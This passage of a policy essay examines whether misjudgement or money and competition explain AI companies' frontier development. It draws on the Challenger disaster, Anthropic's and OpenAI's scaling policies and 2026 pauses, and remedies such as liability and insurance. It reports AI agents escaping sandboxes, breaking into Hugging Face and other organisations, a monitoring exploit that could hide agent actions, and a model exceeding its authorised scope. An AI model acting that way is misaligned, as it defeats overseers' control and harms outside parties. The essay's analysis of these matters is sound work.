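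- Huffman and colleagues (2019) found that managers misremembered feedback on their past performance in a way that kept them overconfident.

Together with the debates, these studies make it quite likely that working for an AI company affects what people believe, but they are weak evidence of how large the effect is.

### The Challenger accident

Routine can also change people's beliefs, even in an organisation that is not run for profit. On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. The rubber O-rings meant to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets had failed and let hot gas through. The night before, engineers at a contractor had objected to the launch because they worried about how cold weather would affect the rings, but managers at NASA, the American space agency, went ahead.

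In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the Challenger accident, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote that engineers and managers disagreed enormously about the risk of losing a shuttle. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expected to lose only one.

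Challenger was lost on the shuttle programme's 25th flight. The engineers' estimate of the risk implied about a 22% chance of losing at least one shuttle in 25 flights, while the managers' estimate implied a chance of only 1 in 4,000. A single accident is usually weak evidence of overconfidence, but the managers' figure was so low that this one made it very hard to defend.

The disagreement was not only between engineers and managers. Feynman also collected estimates of how likely the shuttle's main engines were to cause a mission to fail. Those engines worked properly on Challenger's last flight.

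| Source of the estimate | Chance of failure per mission |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA engineers at the Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

The manufacturer's engineers estimated the risk to be about 33 times lower than NASA's engineers did. They may have been defending their product, which would fit motivated reasoning, but they may also have known the engines better or counted failures differently.

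#### How damage came to look normal

O-rings had come back damaged from several earlier flights. They were not supposed to erode at all, but officials took each safe return as evidence that the damage was acceptable. On one flight, gas had eroded a ring by a third of its radius. An experiment had suggested that a ring would fail only if the damage was three times as deep, so officials said they had a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a new bridge on which a beam cracks a third of the way through under an ordinary load, which an engineer would consider a failure of the design.

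A run of safe flights is weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose someone had first thought that a risk of 1 in 100 per flight and a risk of 1 in 100,000 were equally likely. After 24 safe flights, she should still have thought the higher risk had a 44% chance of being the true one. The damaged rings should then have made her more worried.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance, the gradual acceptance of warning signs as normal because nothing has yet gone wrong. She told Columbia Magazine in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* that when she began her research, the case seemed to involve "amoral, calculating managers who threw caution to the wind". The official report had described severe pressure to launch on time and managers who broke safety rules.

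*Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) explains why Vaughan changed her mind. She checked the three most controversial cases of apparent rule-breaking against NASA's procedures and discovered, more than a year into the project, that the managers had followed the rules. She then traced nearly a decade of decisions about the boosters, using over 122,000 pages of NASA documents and transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators. She concluded in her 1996 book that the launch was a mistake rather than misconduct. The people who approved it had not knowingly traded safety for the schedule, because by then they regarded the damage to the boosters as an acceptable risk.

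#### Did the schedule shape the routine?

Even if the managers followed their rules, a critic can ask why the rules had become so permissive. Feynman blamed the schedule. He wrote that engineers often could not work fast enough to meet the original safety criteria, so people altered the criteria, "subtly, and often with apparently logical arguments", to let flights go ahead on time.

He gave the example of turbine blades in the main engines. At first, two sample engines had to run without failure for twice as long as NASA wanted to certify. When cracks appeared in some blades after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, that time became the new limit, which left no margin. People then defended the system by saying a cracked blade did not count as a failure unless it broke completely.

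This doesn't really refute Vaughan, who also connects the decisions with political and economic forces and argues that those forces shaped what people at NASA saw as normal. Years of pressure had already changed the standard by which they judged the danger, so nobody needed to weigh seven lives against a launch date on the night before the flight. If Feynman is right about the criteria, the incentive account is correct about where the problem began but wrong about what the managers were thinking.

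Pressure did not have this effect everywhere in NASA. Feynman found no such decline in the checking of the shuttle's software, where a separate group tried to find faults in the programmers' work and treated any fault found late as very serious. The software team was under pressure too, since managers had suggested cutting these expensive tests. Drift was therefore not inevitable, though a single comparison can't establish why only one of the teams resisted it.

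The Challenger case also doesn't show that companies never knowingly trade safety for money. Vaughan, in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, acknowledges that Ford documents compared the cost of redesigning the Pinto with the deaths a redesign would prevent. But she thinks researchers have assumed such calculation more often than they have tested for it. She cites Grabosky's review of 17 cases of misconduct in public bodies, which found careful weighing of costs and benefits in only two.

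### Looking for the same processes in AI companies

The comparison with NASA fits AI companies badly in one respect. NASA's managers gave the lowest estimates of the risk, whereas concern at AI companies rises with seniority, if Samuel Marks is right. Leaders at these companies do not seem to have talked themselves into thinking the overall danger is negligible.

The comparison is better for particular safeguards. In June 2026, OpenAI staff let a test continue after an alarm, and AI agents from the same testing programme later broke into another company's systems. The decision to continue could be normalisation of deviance, if earlier alarms had turned out to be harmless and staff had gradually raised their threshold for what counted as serious, or it could have been a single bad decision. To tell which, an investigator would need to know how staff had responded to each earlier alarm and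 whether the written criteria had changed. Vaughan could study NASA because a presidential commission had compelled it to hand over its records, whereas the public has only what the AI companies choose to disclose.

Motivated reasoning is harder to find in documents because people sincerely believe the reasons they give. The few industry respondents in Field's survey were more dismissive of catastrophic risks than the academics, but he surveyed them only once, so they may have held those views before they took their jobs. Asking people to estimate the risks before and after they join a company would address that problem, but it would not show that pay caused any change, because new employees also gain colleagues and inside information.

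Comparing staff who own shares with staff who don't would isolate the effect of money a little better, but the two groups may also differ in seniority and in when they joined. It would be better to track the same people's beliefs before and after a change in their finances that gives them no new information about AI. The date when an employee gains full ownership of shares is suitable because the company usually sets it years in advance. A jump in the company's value is less suitable because it may follow the release of a more capable model.

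A company could also copy the debating study. Before deciding whether to release a model, it could randomly assign staff to prepare the case for or against release, then privately ask each of them for the probability of a serious failure. If the effect were 0.26 standard deviations, as in the debates, and each person gave one answer, the company would need about 230 people on each side for an 80% chance of detecting it. A large developer could run this test, but a small safety team could not do so on its own. The test would measure how much arguing for a release changes employees' beliefs, but not the effect of owning shares for years.

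### Employees who state a high risk and stay

Employees like Evan Hubinger and Neel Nanda put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more. This counts against the simplest version of this explanation, which is that a good salary makes people deny the danger.

One reply is that developers' estimates of the risk would be even higher if they worked elsewhere. This may be true, but the theory becomes impossible to test if critics say this about every estimate, however high. The limit that Kunda described suggests a more useful reply. An employee who cannot honestly dismiss the danger can still adjust a different belief, such as how much her own work reduces it. The belief that her work helps is harder to check, at least as flattering, and enough to justify staying.

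Researchers could look for this kind of bias without knowing the true risk by asking staff at several companies how the danger would change if each company, including their own, closed tomorrow. If staff at company A said that A makes the world safer and B makes it more dangerous, while staff at B said the reverse, at least one group would be wrong about each company. The same pattern at every company would suggest that people tend to favour their own employer. It would not by itself show that employment caused the bias, since people also choose to work for the company they already trust most.

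Normalisation is another possible explanation for why employees stay. Like the anaesthetists who knew their patients' death rate and had grown used to it, they may still estimate the risk honestly but have come to accept a higher one. The two explanations predict different risk estimates. Someone who has only grown used to the danger should give the same estimate as a similar outsider but be less willing to stop work because of it.

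These employees may also have no bias, and some may be right that the danger would be greater without them. Their salaries give others a reason to check that argument, but don't make it wrong.

### How an incentive can work through belief

If rewards can change beliefs, a sincere developer may still have an incentive problem. In the decision model, a developer that weighed everyone's gains and losses would accept a risk of up to 3.8%. Suppose the evidence supports an estimate of 15%. A developer that starts with this estimate will not build. But if it pays its staff in shares, asks them to defend the project in public, and after a few years sincerely puts the risk at 2%, it will build, believing that this is best for the world.

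Removing the shares at this point would not stop the developer, because its estimate would still be 2%. The test of changing only the payoffs or only the beliefs would make this look like a pure failure of belief. But if nobody had handed out the shares, the estimate would have stayed at 15% and the developer would not have built. The incentive led the developer to build by making it overconfident, so the result of the test depends on when the payoffs change.

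Evidence of sincerity also becomes less useful for choosing between the explanations. The way the chief executives studied by Malmendier and Tate handled their own money suggests they believed in their decisions, but it doesn't show where the belief came from. An AI executive who keeps all his shares and tells his family not to worry may be honest, and might still have reached a different view if he had stayed at a university.

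In the experiments, people who expected to persuade others shifted their estimates by four to six points, from a starting point near 50%. This doesn't show that incentives can move an estimate from 15% to 2%, and nobody knows how large the shift would be for beliefs about a rare disaster. If a developer's estimate also fell by four points, the decision would change only if the estimate had started between 3.8% and about 7.8%. A larger gap between a developer's estimate and the evidence would require either a much stronger effect than the one in the experiments or another cause, such as a bad argument or the selection of optimists.

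## Which explanation fits the decisions the companies made?

Even sincere beliefs about the danger cannot establish why a developer's leaders build frontier AI, because their rewards may have helped form those beliefs. Their decisions provide some further evidence. A stated reason is more credible if someone gave it before needing an excuse, and a precaution is more credible if the company gave something up to take it.

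### Founding OpenAI and Anthropic

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk about AI. He had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing it, and thought "the answer is almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which the technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit and the researchers would receive "startup-like compensation". Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the email, which became public through Musk's lawsuit against Altman. According to Tom's Hardware, Musk answered that the idea was "probably worth a conversation". OpenAI announced its founding that December.

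Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody justified OpenAI by pointing to China when it began. Altman's email is consistent with that, since the rival he had in mind was Google. But it is strong evidence against the broader claim that developers invented the race argument later to excuse a decision they had already made. Altman was writing to a possible backer who distrusted Google, so he may have picked the argument most likely to persuade him, but he made it in private before the company existed.

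Yudkowsky and Soares also think that anyone who sincerely feared a race would at least bring up a treaty. Altman did begin by asking whether people could stop AI altogether, but he dismissed the idea in one sentence, answering "almost definitely not." That is a very confident forecast about the rest of the world, and his whole case depends on it. If he was right, he was responding to his situation, as the incentive account says. If governments could have agreed on limits in 2015, he was mistaken about other people, however well he judged the technology. Nobody can now find out which is true, partly because OpenAI's success made an agreement harder to reach.

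Altman also didn't explain in the email why Google would build AI badly. Google's intention to build it is a good reason for someone else to do so only if the newcomer would do it better. Musk's answer concerned who would control AI. In 2016 he wrote of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, that "if they win, it will be really bad news", and he feared that its head, Demis Hassabis, might create a dictatorship. That fear makes winning more important without making anyone more careful. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, it corresponds to high enmity, which makes teams cut safety. An email in the Tech Emails collection about early plans describes the mission as "to create the first general AI" and use it to empower individuals.

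There is also some evidence about hubris. According to emails that OpenAI has published, Altman proposed a board in November 2015 consisting of himself, Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever, who would elect two outsiders. The bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. The proposal acknowledged the danger, and a founder who wants to bind himself doesn't seem contemptuous of limits. But five people would have been consenting on behalf of everyone else, and part of the charge of hubris is that developers lack the standing to do that. The rule also covered only releases, so it would not have applied when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing in 2026.

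Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, has given a different reason for building frontier models. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company said that some of the most serious safety problems may appear only in very capable systems, so researchers need such systems to study them. That would justify building a powerful model even if Anthropic had no rivals, though it would not by itself justify selling one. The company's later policy documents rely much more on competition. Anthropic's history therefore fits slightly better than OpenAI's with the claim that the race argument came afterwards, but a publication date is poor evidence of when its authors first had the idea.

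Musk's remark about preferring to be a participant rather than a spectator came still later, in a talk at a Y Combinator event. *Elon Musk CEO Tesla / SpaceX / xAI* (Founderboat, 2025) dates the talk to 17 June 2025, two years after he founded xAI. The following month he said that AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that he wanted to be there to see it even if it wasn't (Hetzner, *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*, 2025).

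Someone can reason like this without underrating the danger or wanting money. If staying out would save nobody, even curiosity is enough reason to take part. Musk's earlier emails show that he once had a more demanding reason, to stop the wrong people from winning.

This evidence doesn't distinguish an accurate fear of rivals from the selection effect. Anyone who founded a company to prevent a worse one would have written something like Altman's email, whether or not their company would help.

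### Anthropic's promise to pause

In 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which defined levels of capability and the safeguards each level would require. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The commitment did not depend on what other companies did.

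Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped it. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic attributes the change to a "collective action problem". It argues that the risk to society depends on all developers together, and that if a careful one paused while the others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful developer would also lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore distinguishes its own plans, which it expects to carry out whatever its rivals do, from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone.

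Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, which roughly means one that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
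- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Both situations look unlikely. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). If so, Anthropic will rarely have a significant lead. It will also struggle to get strong evidence about every competitor, since OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* complains that companies make safety decisions without knowing whether others work to comparable standards. In the most likely case, a close race that includes at least one careless company, the policy does not commit Anthropic to any delay.

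The incentive account predicts this kind of change quite well. In its policy, Anthropic discusses sabotage by AI systems and warns that it cannot guarantee the safety of AI that automates research, which suggests that it did not weaken its promises because it had come to think AI less dangerous. The company also referred to rivals when it explained the change publicly. Firstpost reports that Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, and Semafor reports that an executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

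But the decision also depended on Anthropic's beliefs. Anthropic concedes in the policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so it changed its promise because of a forecast about its rivals. It also assumes that it is one of the responsible developers. If its precautions are no better than other companies', a pause would not give the lead to a less careful developer, and its argument would rest on overplacement.

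The original promise may have been overconfident too. A company that promises to stop unless its safeguards are ready presumably expects them to be ready, or expects to be willing to stop. By 2026 Anthropic had decided that specifying a fixed list of controls for future systems was "overly rigid". A board member, quoted by Semafor, contrasted the new flexibility with "tying [ourselves] to the mast". But that comparison favours a binding promise, because Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast when he expected the Sirens to overpower his judgement. If money and competition can distort a company's beliefs, a promise it cannot easily revise is most useful when the company finds it most inconvenient.

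Normalisation of deviance predicts a gradual series of relaxations, each supported by a reasonable argument. The policy's record of changes includes some relaxations. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped treating an AI system's ability to copy and sustain itself as an automatic trigger for stricter safeguards, because it had concluded that the capability did not require them at the level it first set. It also lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to as much as six. In May 2025 it stopped requiring one of its security standards to protect against sophisticated insiders.

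These changes resemble the altered safety criteria that Feynman described at NASA, but others made the policy stricter. For example, Anthropic added thresholds for AI that accelerates AI research, and version 3.0 introduced regular public reports on risk. The removal of the pledge to pause was also neither gradual nor hidden. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by 8 July 2026, and version 3.4 still had an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

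### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI made its safeguards partly dependent on its rivals ten months before Anthropic did. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), if another developer builds or releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own safeguard requirements. To do so, it must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that the change does not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause.

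The conditions make the clause narrower than Anthropic's change because they require actual conduct by a rival, not just a forecast. But how far OpenAI can lower its safeguards depends on the rival's. If the rival has almost none, OpenAI could give up most of its own and still be more protective. The condition about overall risk is also loose. Suppose a rival's system has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and OpenAI's independent risk rises from 1% to 5% when it lowers its safeguards. The chance of at least one disaster rises from 10.9% to 14.5%. The framework sets no numerical threshold for a meaningful increase. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision, which the board can reverse.

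OpenAI's reasoning, like Anthropic's, is about rivals and not about the danger being small. In the same document, OpenAI wrote that its systems would soon be able to create a meaningful risk of severe harm. An overconfident company might not have included a clause about rivals, because it would have expected its safeguards to be cheap and effective. The two companies' clauses also look similar, which would make sense if competition pushed both in the same direction. However, people who read each other's papers can also share a mistaken argument.

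A less noticed passage of the framework is harder to explain by incentives. OpenAI warned in April 2025 that models with strong hacking skills and long-range autonomy might bypass "sandboxing or monitoring", which would undermine its ability to control every other risk. Fifteen months later, its agents got out of a sandbox that was almost their only restraint. At least some people at OpenAI had correctly described the danger in the document that was supposed to govern such tests. Perhaps the managers running the tests thought their models were not yet that capable, or nobody connected the warning to the tests. Critics who believe that developers state dangers without feeling them could reasonably cite this case, although a large organisation can also fail to act on a warning that its writers felt strongly.

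In 2025 OpenAI also promised to halt development of any model with "Critical" capabilities, the highest level in the framework, until it had specified adequate safeguards. The company began rewriting the framework in August 2026, as a model called Astra approached that level in cybersecurity (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the Critical level.

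OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the limit, which makes it less suspicious that the rules changed as a product neared it. Constantin also reports that the company's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. A company that merely wanted looser rules would have no reason to accept that overhead. OpenAI accepted it only after the breach, which fits either a higher estimate of the danger or a greater fear of the consequences of another breach.

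### Pauses and delays in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both wrote policies that made it easier to continue development, but each later slowed down at least once without waiting for its rivals to do the same. Axios reported OpenAI's pause in August, and *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes Anthropic's pause that month. The table shows the situation in early December 2026.

| Decision | When | How it stands |
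|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused reinforcement learning aimed at deployment, and held back its largest planned training run | August | The pause lasted two weeks, and the large run restarted on 28 August |
| Anthropic halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused riskier training environments | August | Unclear whether all the evaluations have restarted |
| OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | 20 September | Training resumed on 1 October |
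| OpenAI shelved the October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra | September | OpenAI still described it as held back on 18 November |
| Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model | November | Training is due to start in January 2027 |

A company that pauses while its rivals continue gives up some of its lead, so it may well have become more worried about the danger. But the incidents of that summer also made another failure more damaging to the company. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Any of them might complain publicly or sue.

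The pause alone cannot distinguish between these explanations, as the decision model shows. A developer that stands to gain 10 or lose 30 accepts a risk of up to 25%, so it goes ahead if it estimates the risk at 15%. It stops if it raises that estimate to 30% after an incident. It also stops if its estimate stays at 15% but the incident doubles its potential loss to 60, because the threshold falls to about 14%.

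The conditions for restarting training are a little more evidence about which explanation fits. OpenAI paused in September after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. Before restarting, it set teams of agents to attack its defences. The agents escaped sandboxes and reached the live internet through flaws the company had not known about, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI repaired the flaws and then resumed training with internet access blocked.

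OpenAI's search for new weaknesses is some evidence that it doubted its own defences, because a company that only wanted to look responsible could have waited for attention to fade. The doubt was justified. The agents found these routes two months after the Hugging Face breach, which suggests that the repairs made in between were less thorough than the company had hoped. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, found further problems. They reported on 22 October that an exploit in OpenAI's internal system could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the repairs.

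OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, more than three weeks after it happened. The delay could have brought the company some undeserved credit for caution. OpenAI may also have had an innocent reason to wait. Its tests had exposed a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, and publishing the details before a fix was available would have helped attackers.

The shelved release is a weaker test of concern for society. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, 2026) relayed a report that GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Customers don't want software that exceeds its instructions, so even a purely selfish company might have held it back. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the decision as taking more time to meet the company's safety standards, and says that its new requirements slow releases. It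 would help to know how freely OpenAI's staff could use the model in the meantime, because a company worried only about its customers would have less reason to restrict internal use than one worried about losing control.

Anthropic's delay in November is probably the best evidence against a simple incentive account. Amodei wrote that the company had put off pretraining by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He said the delay was not prompted by an incident or by a credible concern that one had occurred. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from making models more capable to projects that included alignment.

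Anthropic's six-week delay was a considerable sacrifice in a close race. If its nearest rival was three months behind, the delay used up nearly half its lead, while OpenAI's 11-day pause would have used up about an eighth of a similar lead. Anthropic's policy did not seem to require the delay, because the company had no obvious significant lead and little way of verifying every rival's precautions.

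The delay does not necessarily mean that Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk. Amodei said it had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security", and people can raise a standard without changing their beliefs about the danger, as the anaesthetists did when they stopped tolerating a familiar death rate. A cynic could also say that the delay helped the company, because Amodei was asking governments to regulate the pace of development and would have been less persuasive if Anthropic had been training as fast as it could. The delay didn't affect the models Anthropic was already selling, so most of the cost would come later.

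Semafor reported in February that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested no single company could slow down without help from regulators. Events have since shown this to be false if taken literally, but a delay of weeks does not show that a company could stop for a year while its rivals caught up and overtook it. OpenAI says that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost" and cites this as a reason for shared standards. It has an interest in emphasising the disadvantage, but a company that took the danger seriously and feared losing ground would be expected to make the same request.

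### Zuckerberg and the companies that want a slowdown

In September 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. Amodei had just called on the industry to pace its progress, and Altman had agreed. All three run companies that compete for similar researchers, chips and customers, so their positions should have been closer if competition alone determined what executives say.

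One explanation is that Zuckerberg thinks the danger is smaller or easier to control. Another is that he trusts companies to be careful without coordinating. To support this second view, he could cite Meta's delay of its Muse model and the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic, which show that companies sometimes hold back on their own. His opponents would reply that the companies acted only after AI agents had broken into real organisations, and that the next failure might be worse.

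But the three companies' incentives are similar rather than identical. A general slowdown tends to preserve the companies' current ranking, which suits a leader better than a company trying to catch up. If Zuckerberg thinks Meta is behind, he has a commercial reason to oppose a slowdown, and if Amodei and Altman think they are ahead, they have a commercial reason to support one. In that case, their disagreement would be weak evidence of what any of them thinks about the danger.

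Comparing people within one company avoids part of this problem. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, sounded more worried in his November post than Zuckerberg had in September, and Meta's competitive position cannot explain a difference between two of its own leaders. The difference may be small, though, because Wang did not say that Meta would slow down. Zuckerberg's view may also have changed in the roughly two months between their statements.

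### The decisions compared

Most of the decisions fit more than one explanation, so the last column lists evidence that could help to separate them.

| Decision | Misjudgement or hubris | Money and competition | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding OpenAI | Altman was very sure that nobody could stop AI, and a board of five would have decided for everyone | Altman feared that Google would be first | Whether the founders seriously explored an agreement with Google or governments |
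| Founding Anthropic | The founders may have overrated how much a safer company would help | A safety laboratory needs costly models, which it can pay for by selling access | The founders' private reasons from 2021 |
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause | The original promise may have been too optimistic, and Anthropic may overrate its own care | Strong fit, since the stated reason is what rivals might do | Internal estimates of the risk before and after the change |
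| OpenAI's clause about rivals | Weak fit, since OpenAI expected serious dangers soon | Strong fit, for the same reason as Anthropic's change | How far OpenAI lowers its safeguards if it ever uses the clause |
| OpenAI's pauses | New flaws corrected its confidence in its defences | Another breach would have cost it more after the summer | Whether it pauses for a danger that the public doesn't know about |
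| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | Tests apparently revealed a problem OpenAI had not expected | Customers would also have disliked an unreliable model | How far OpenAI restricted the model's use by its own staff |
| Anthropic delays pretraining | It adopted a stricter standard, perhaps without a new estimate of the risk | Poor fit with a simple race, though the delay made its calls for regulation more credible | Whether it delays again if a rival pulls ahead |
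| Zuckerberg sees no need for a general slowdown | He may underrate the danger, or Amodei and Altman may overrate it | A company that is behind loses more from a slowdown | Whether his view changes if Meta takes the lead |

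## Which remedies follow from each explanation?

Most of the companies' decisions fit more than one explanation, so lawmakers may have to choose remedies before anyone has established the cause. The table sorts the main proposals by what they change.

| Remedy | What it changes | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Scored safety forecasts, independent evaluators, published safety cases | The developer's beliefs | The developer profits from a risk it already estimates correctly |
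| Liability | The developer's payoffs | The developer thinks disaster unlikely, or could not pay for one |
| Compulsory insurance | Payoffs, using the insurer's estimate of the risk | The insurer is too optimistic, or the harm is too large to insure |
| Binding agreements between rivals | Payoffs, by removing the reason to race | All the rivals underrate the danger, or ignore harm to others |
| Licences and powers to stop a project | Neither | The authority misjudges the danger or will not act |

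### Evaluators and safety cases

Someone who thinks developers misjudge the danger will want to give them better information. Scored forecasts would show a company how often its past judgements about safety were wrong, and independent evaluators can look for problems that its staff have missed. Publishing a safety case, which is an evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough to use, lets outsiders challenge its weakest step.

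But better information alone did not stop the developer in the decision model, because its private payoffs still made the true risk acceptable.

Writing a safety case may make a company's staff more confident that its system is safe, as debaters came to believe the side they had to argue. To counter this, the company could ask a second team, with the same time and access, to write the case against release.

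On 15 October 2026, Anthropic said that six employees of METR, an outside evaluator, had office space, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessors. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the company cannot veto METR's findings about risks and incidents. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public. METR has no access to customer data or the design of the models. Other evaluators have less freedom. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, still needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

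Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" (quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). He expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that developers have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

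The companies also choose their own evaluators. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic says evaluators must not own a stake in the company or depend on it financially. That guards against motivated reasoning, but evaluators without financial ties can still share a developer's assumptions. In METR's own trial, outside experts shared the programmers' faith in AI tools. Engineers from aviation or nuclear power might bring different assumptions, but they would need longer to understand the systems.

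Evaluators who can publish their findings also change companies' incentives. A company that expects METR to report a skipped test has a reason to run it, even if its managers think the test is pointless.

### Liability and insurance

Liability makes a company pay for harm it causes to others. In the decision model, the developer loses 30 in a disaster and everyone else loses 970. The table shows what happens if the developer must also pay damages, depending on how much it can pay.

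| Damages the developer can pay | Highest risk it accepts | If it estimates 2% | If it estimates 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | goes ahead | goes ahead |
| 100 | 7.1% | goes ahead | stops |
| 970 | 1.0% | stops | stops |

A developer that can pay at most 100 in damages stops if it estimates the risk correctly, but goes ahead if it is overconfident. Limited funds and a low risk estimate both reduce the damages it expects to pay, and their effects multiply. At the true risk of 15%, the expected harm to other people is 145.5. A developer that puts the risk at 2% and can pay only 100 expects to pay 2, about a seventieth of that harm.

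Full liability stops even the overconfident developer, because the developer pays for everyone's losses but receives only its own share of the gains. It would also stop a project whose true risk was 2%, even though society would expect to gain from the project. No company could pay damages for human extinction, and no court would exist to order payment.

Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" if it lacks the assets to compensate its victims. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, finds little sign that the major AI developers are judgment-proof in this traditional sense. Trout thinks the race for market share and the overconfidence of founders in a young industry, among other factors, weaken liability more. People often treat very small probabilities as zero. Managers also tend to hold their posts for only a few years, so they may give little weight to a disaster that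 might happen in ten years, after they have left.

Insurance can help with these problems because the insurer estimates the risk and the developer pays the premium up front. Suppose the law requires the developer to buy cover for 100 in damages. An insurer that puts the risk at 15% must charge at least 15 to break even. The overconfident developer expected to gain 9.2 from the project, so with the premium it expects to lose at least 5.8 and stops, even though its own estimate of the risk hasn't changed.

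However, this depends on the insurer's estimate of the risk and on how much the policy covers. If the insurer also puts the risk at 2%, it might charge only 2, and the overconfident developer will go ahead. A developer that correctly estimates 15% will also go ahead, though it would have stopped if it had to pay the 100 itself. This is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay for an accident. If the policy covered only 50, an insurer that estimated the risk correctly would charge 7.5, too little to stop the overconfident developer.

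Trout gives reasons to expect insurers to judge rare disasters better than their customers do. Experienced insurers seem to have learned to charge more when a risk is uncertain. European rules require insurers to hold enough capital to survive a year's foreseeable losses with 99.5% confidence, so they have to study unlikely events. Trout also cites evidence from environmental accidents that compulsory insurance can reduce harm. But insurers have sometimes underpriced policies to win customers, or helped customers hide information.

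Trout therefore proposes a narrow insurance mandate for catastrophic risks, with a specialised insurer ideally owned collectively by its policyholders. The rules would bar developers from insuring themselves through subsidiaries. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research but would presumably benefit from more demand for such insurance. Even a well-designed policy could not cover extinction, because the insurer would not survive to pay.

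### Agreements to slow down

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI progress. They included Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta AI. They mainly blamed competition, saying that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together did not yet exist.

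The signatories did not ask for a pause, as reported in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, and they disagreed about what should come next. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberately slowing progress might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, valued the statement because it would help people see that others also thought coordination might be necessary. That could matter even without a treaty, since some companies may be racing only because they expect others to.

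Competition may not be the whole problem. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman called the Hugging Face attack the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally". He soon suggested that companies might have to slow down. He had been warning about AI for more than ten years, so he apparently needed more than warnings to take slowing down seriously.

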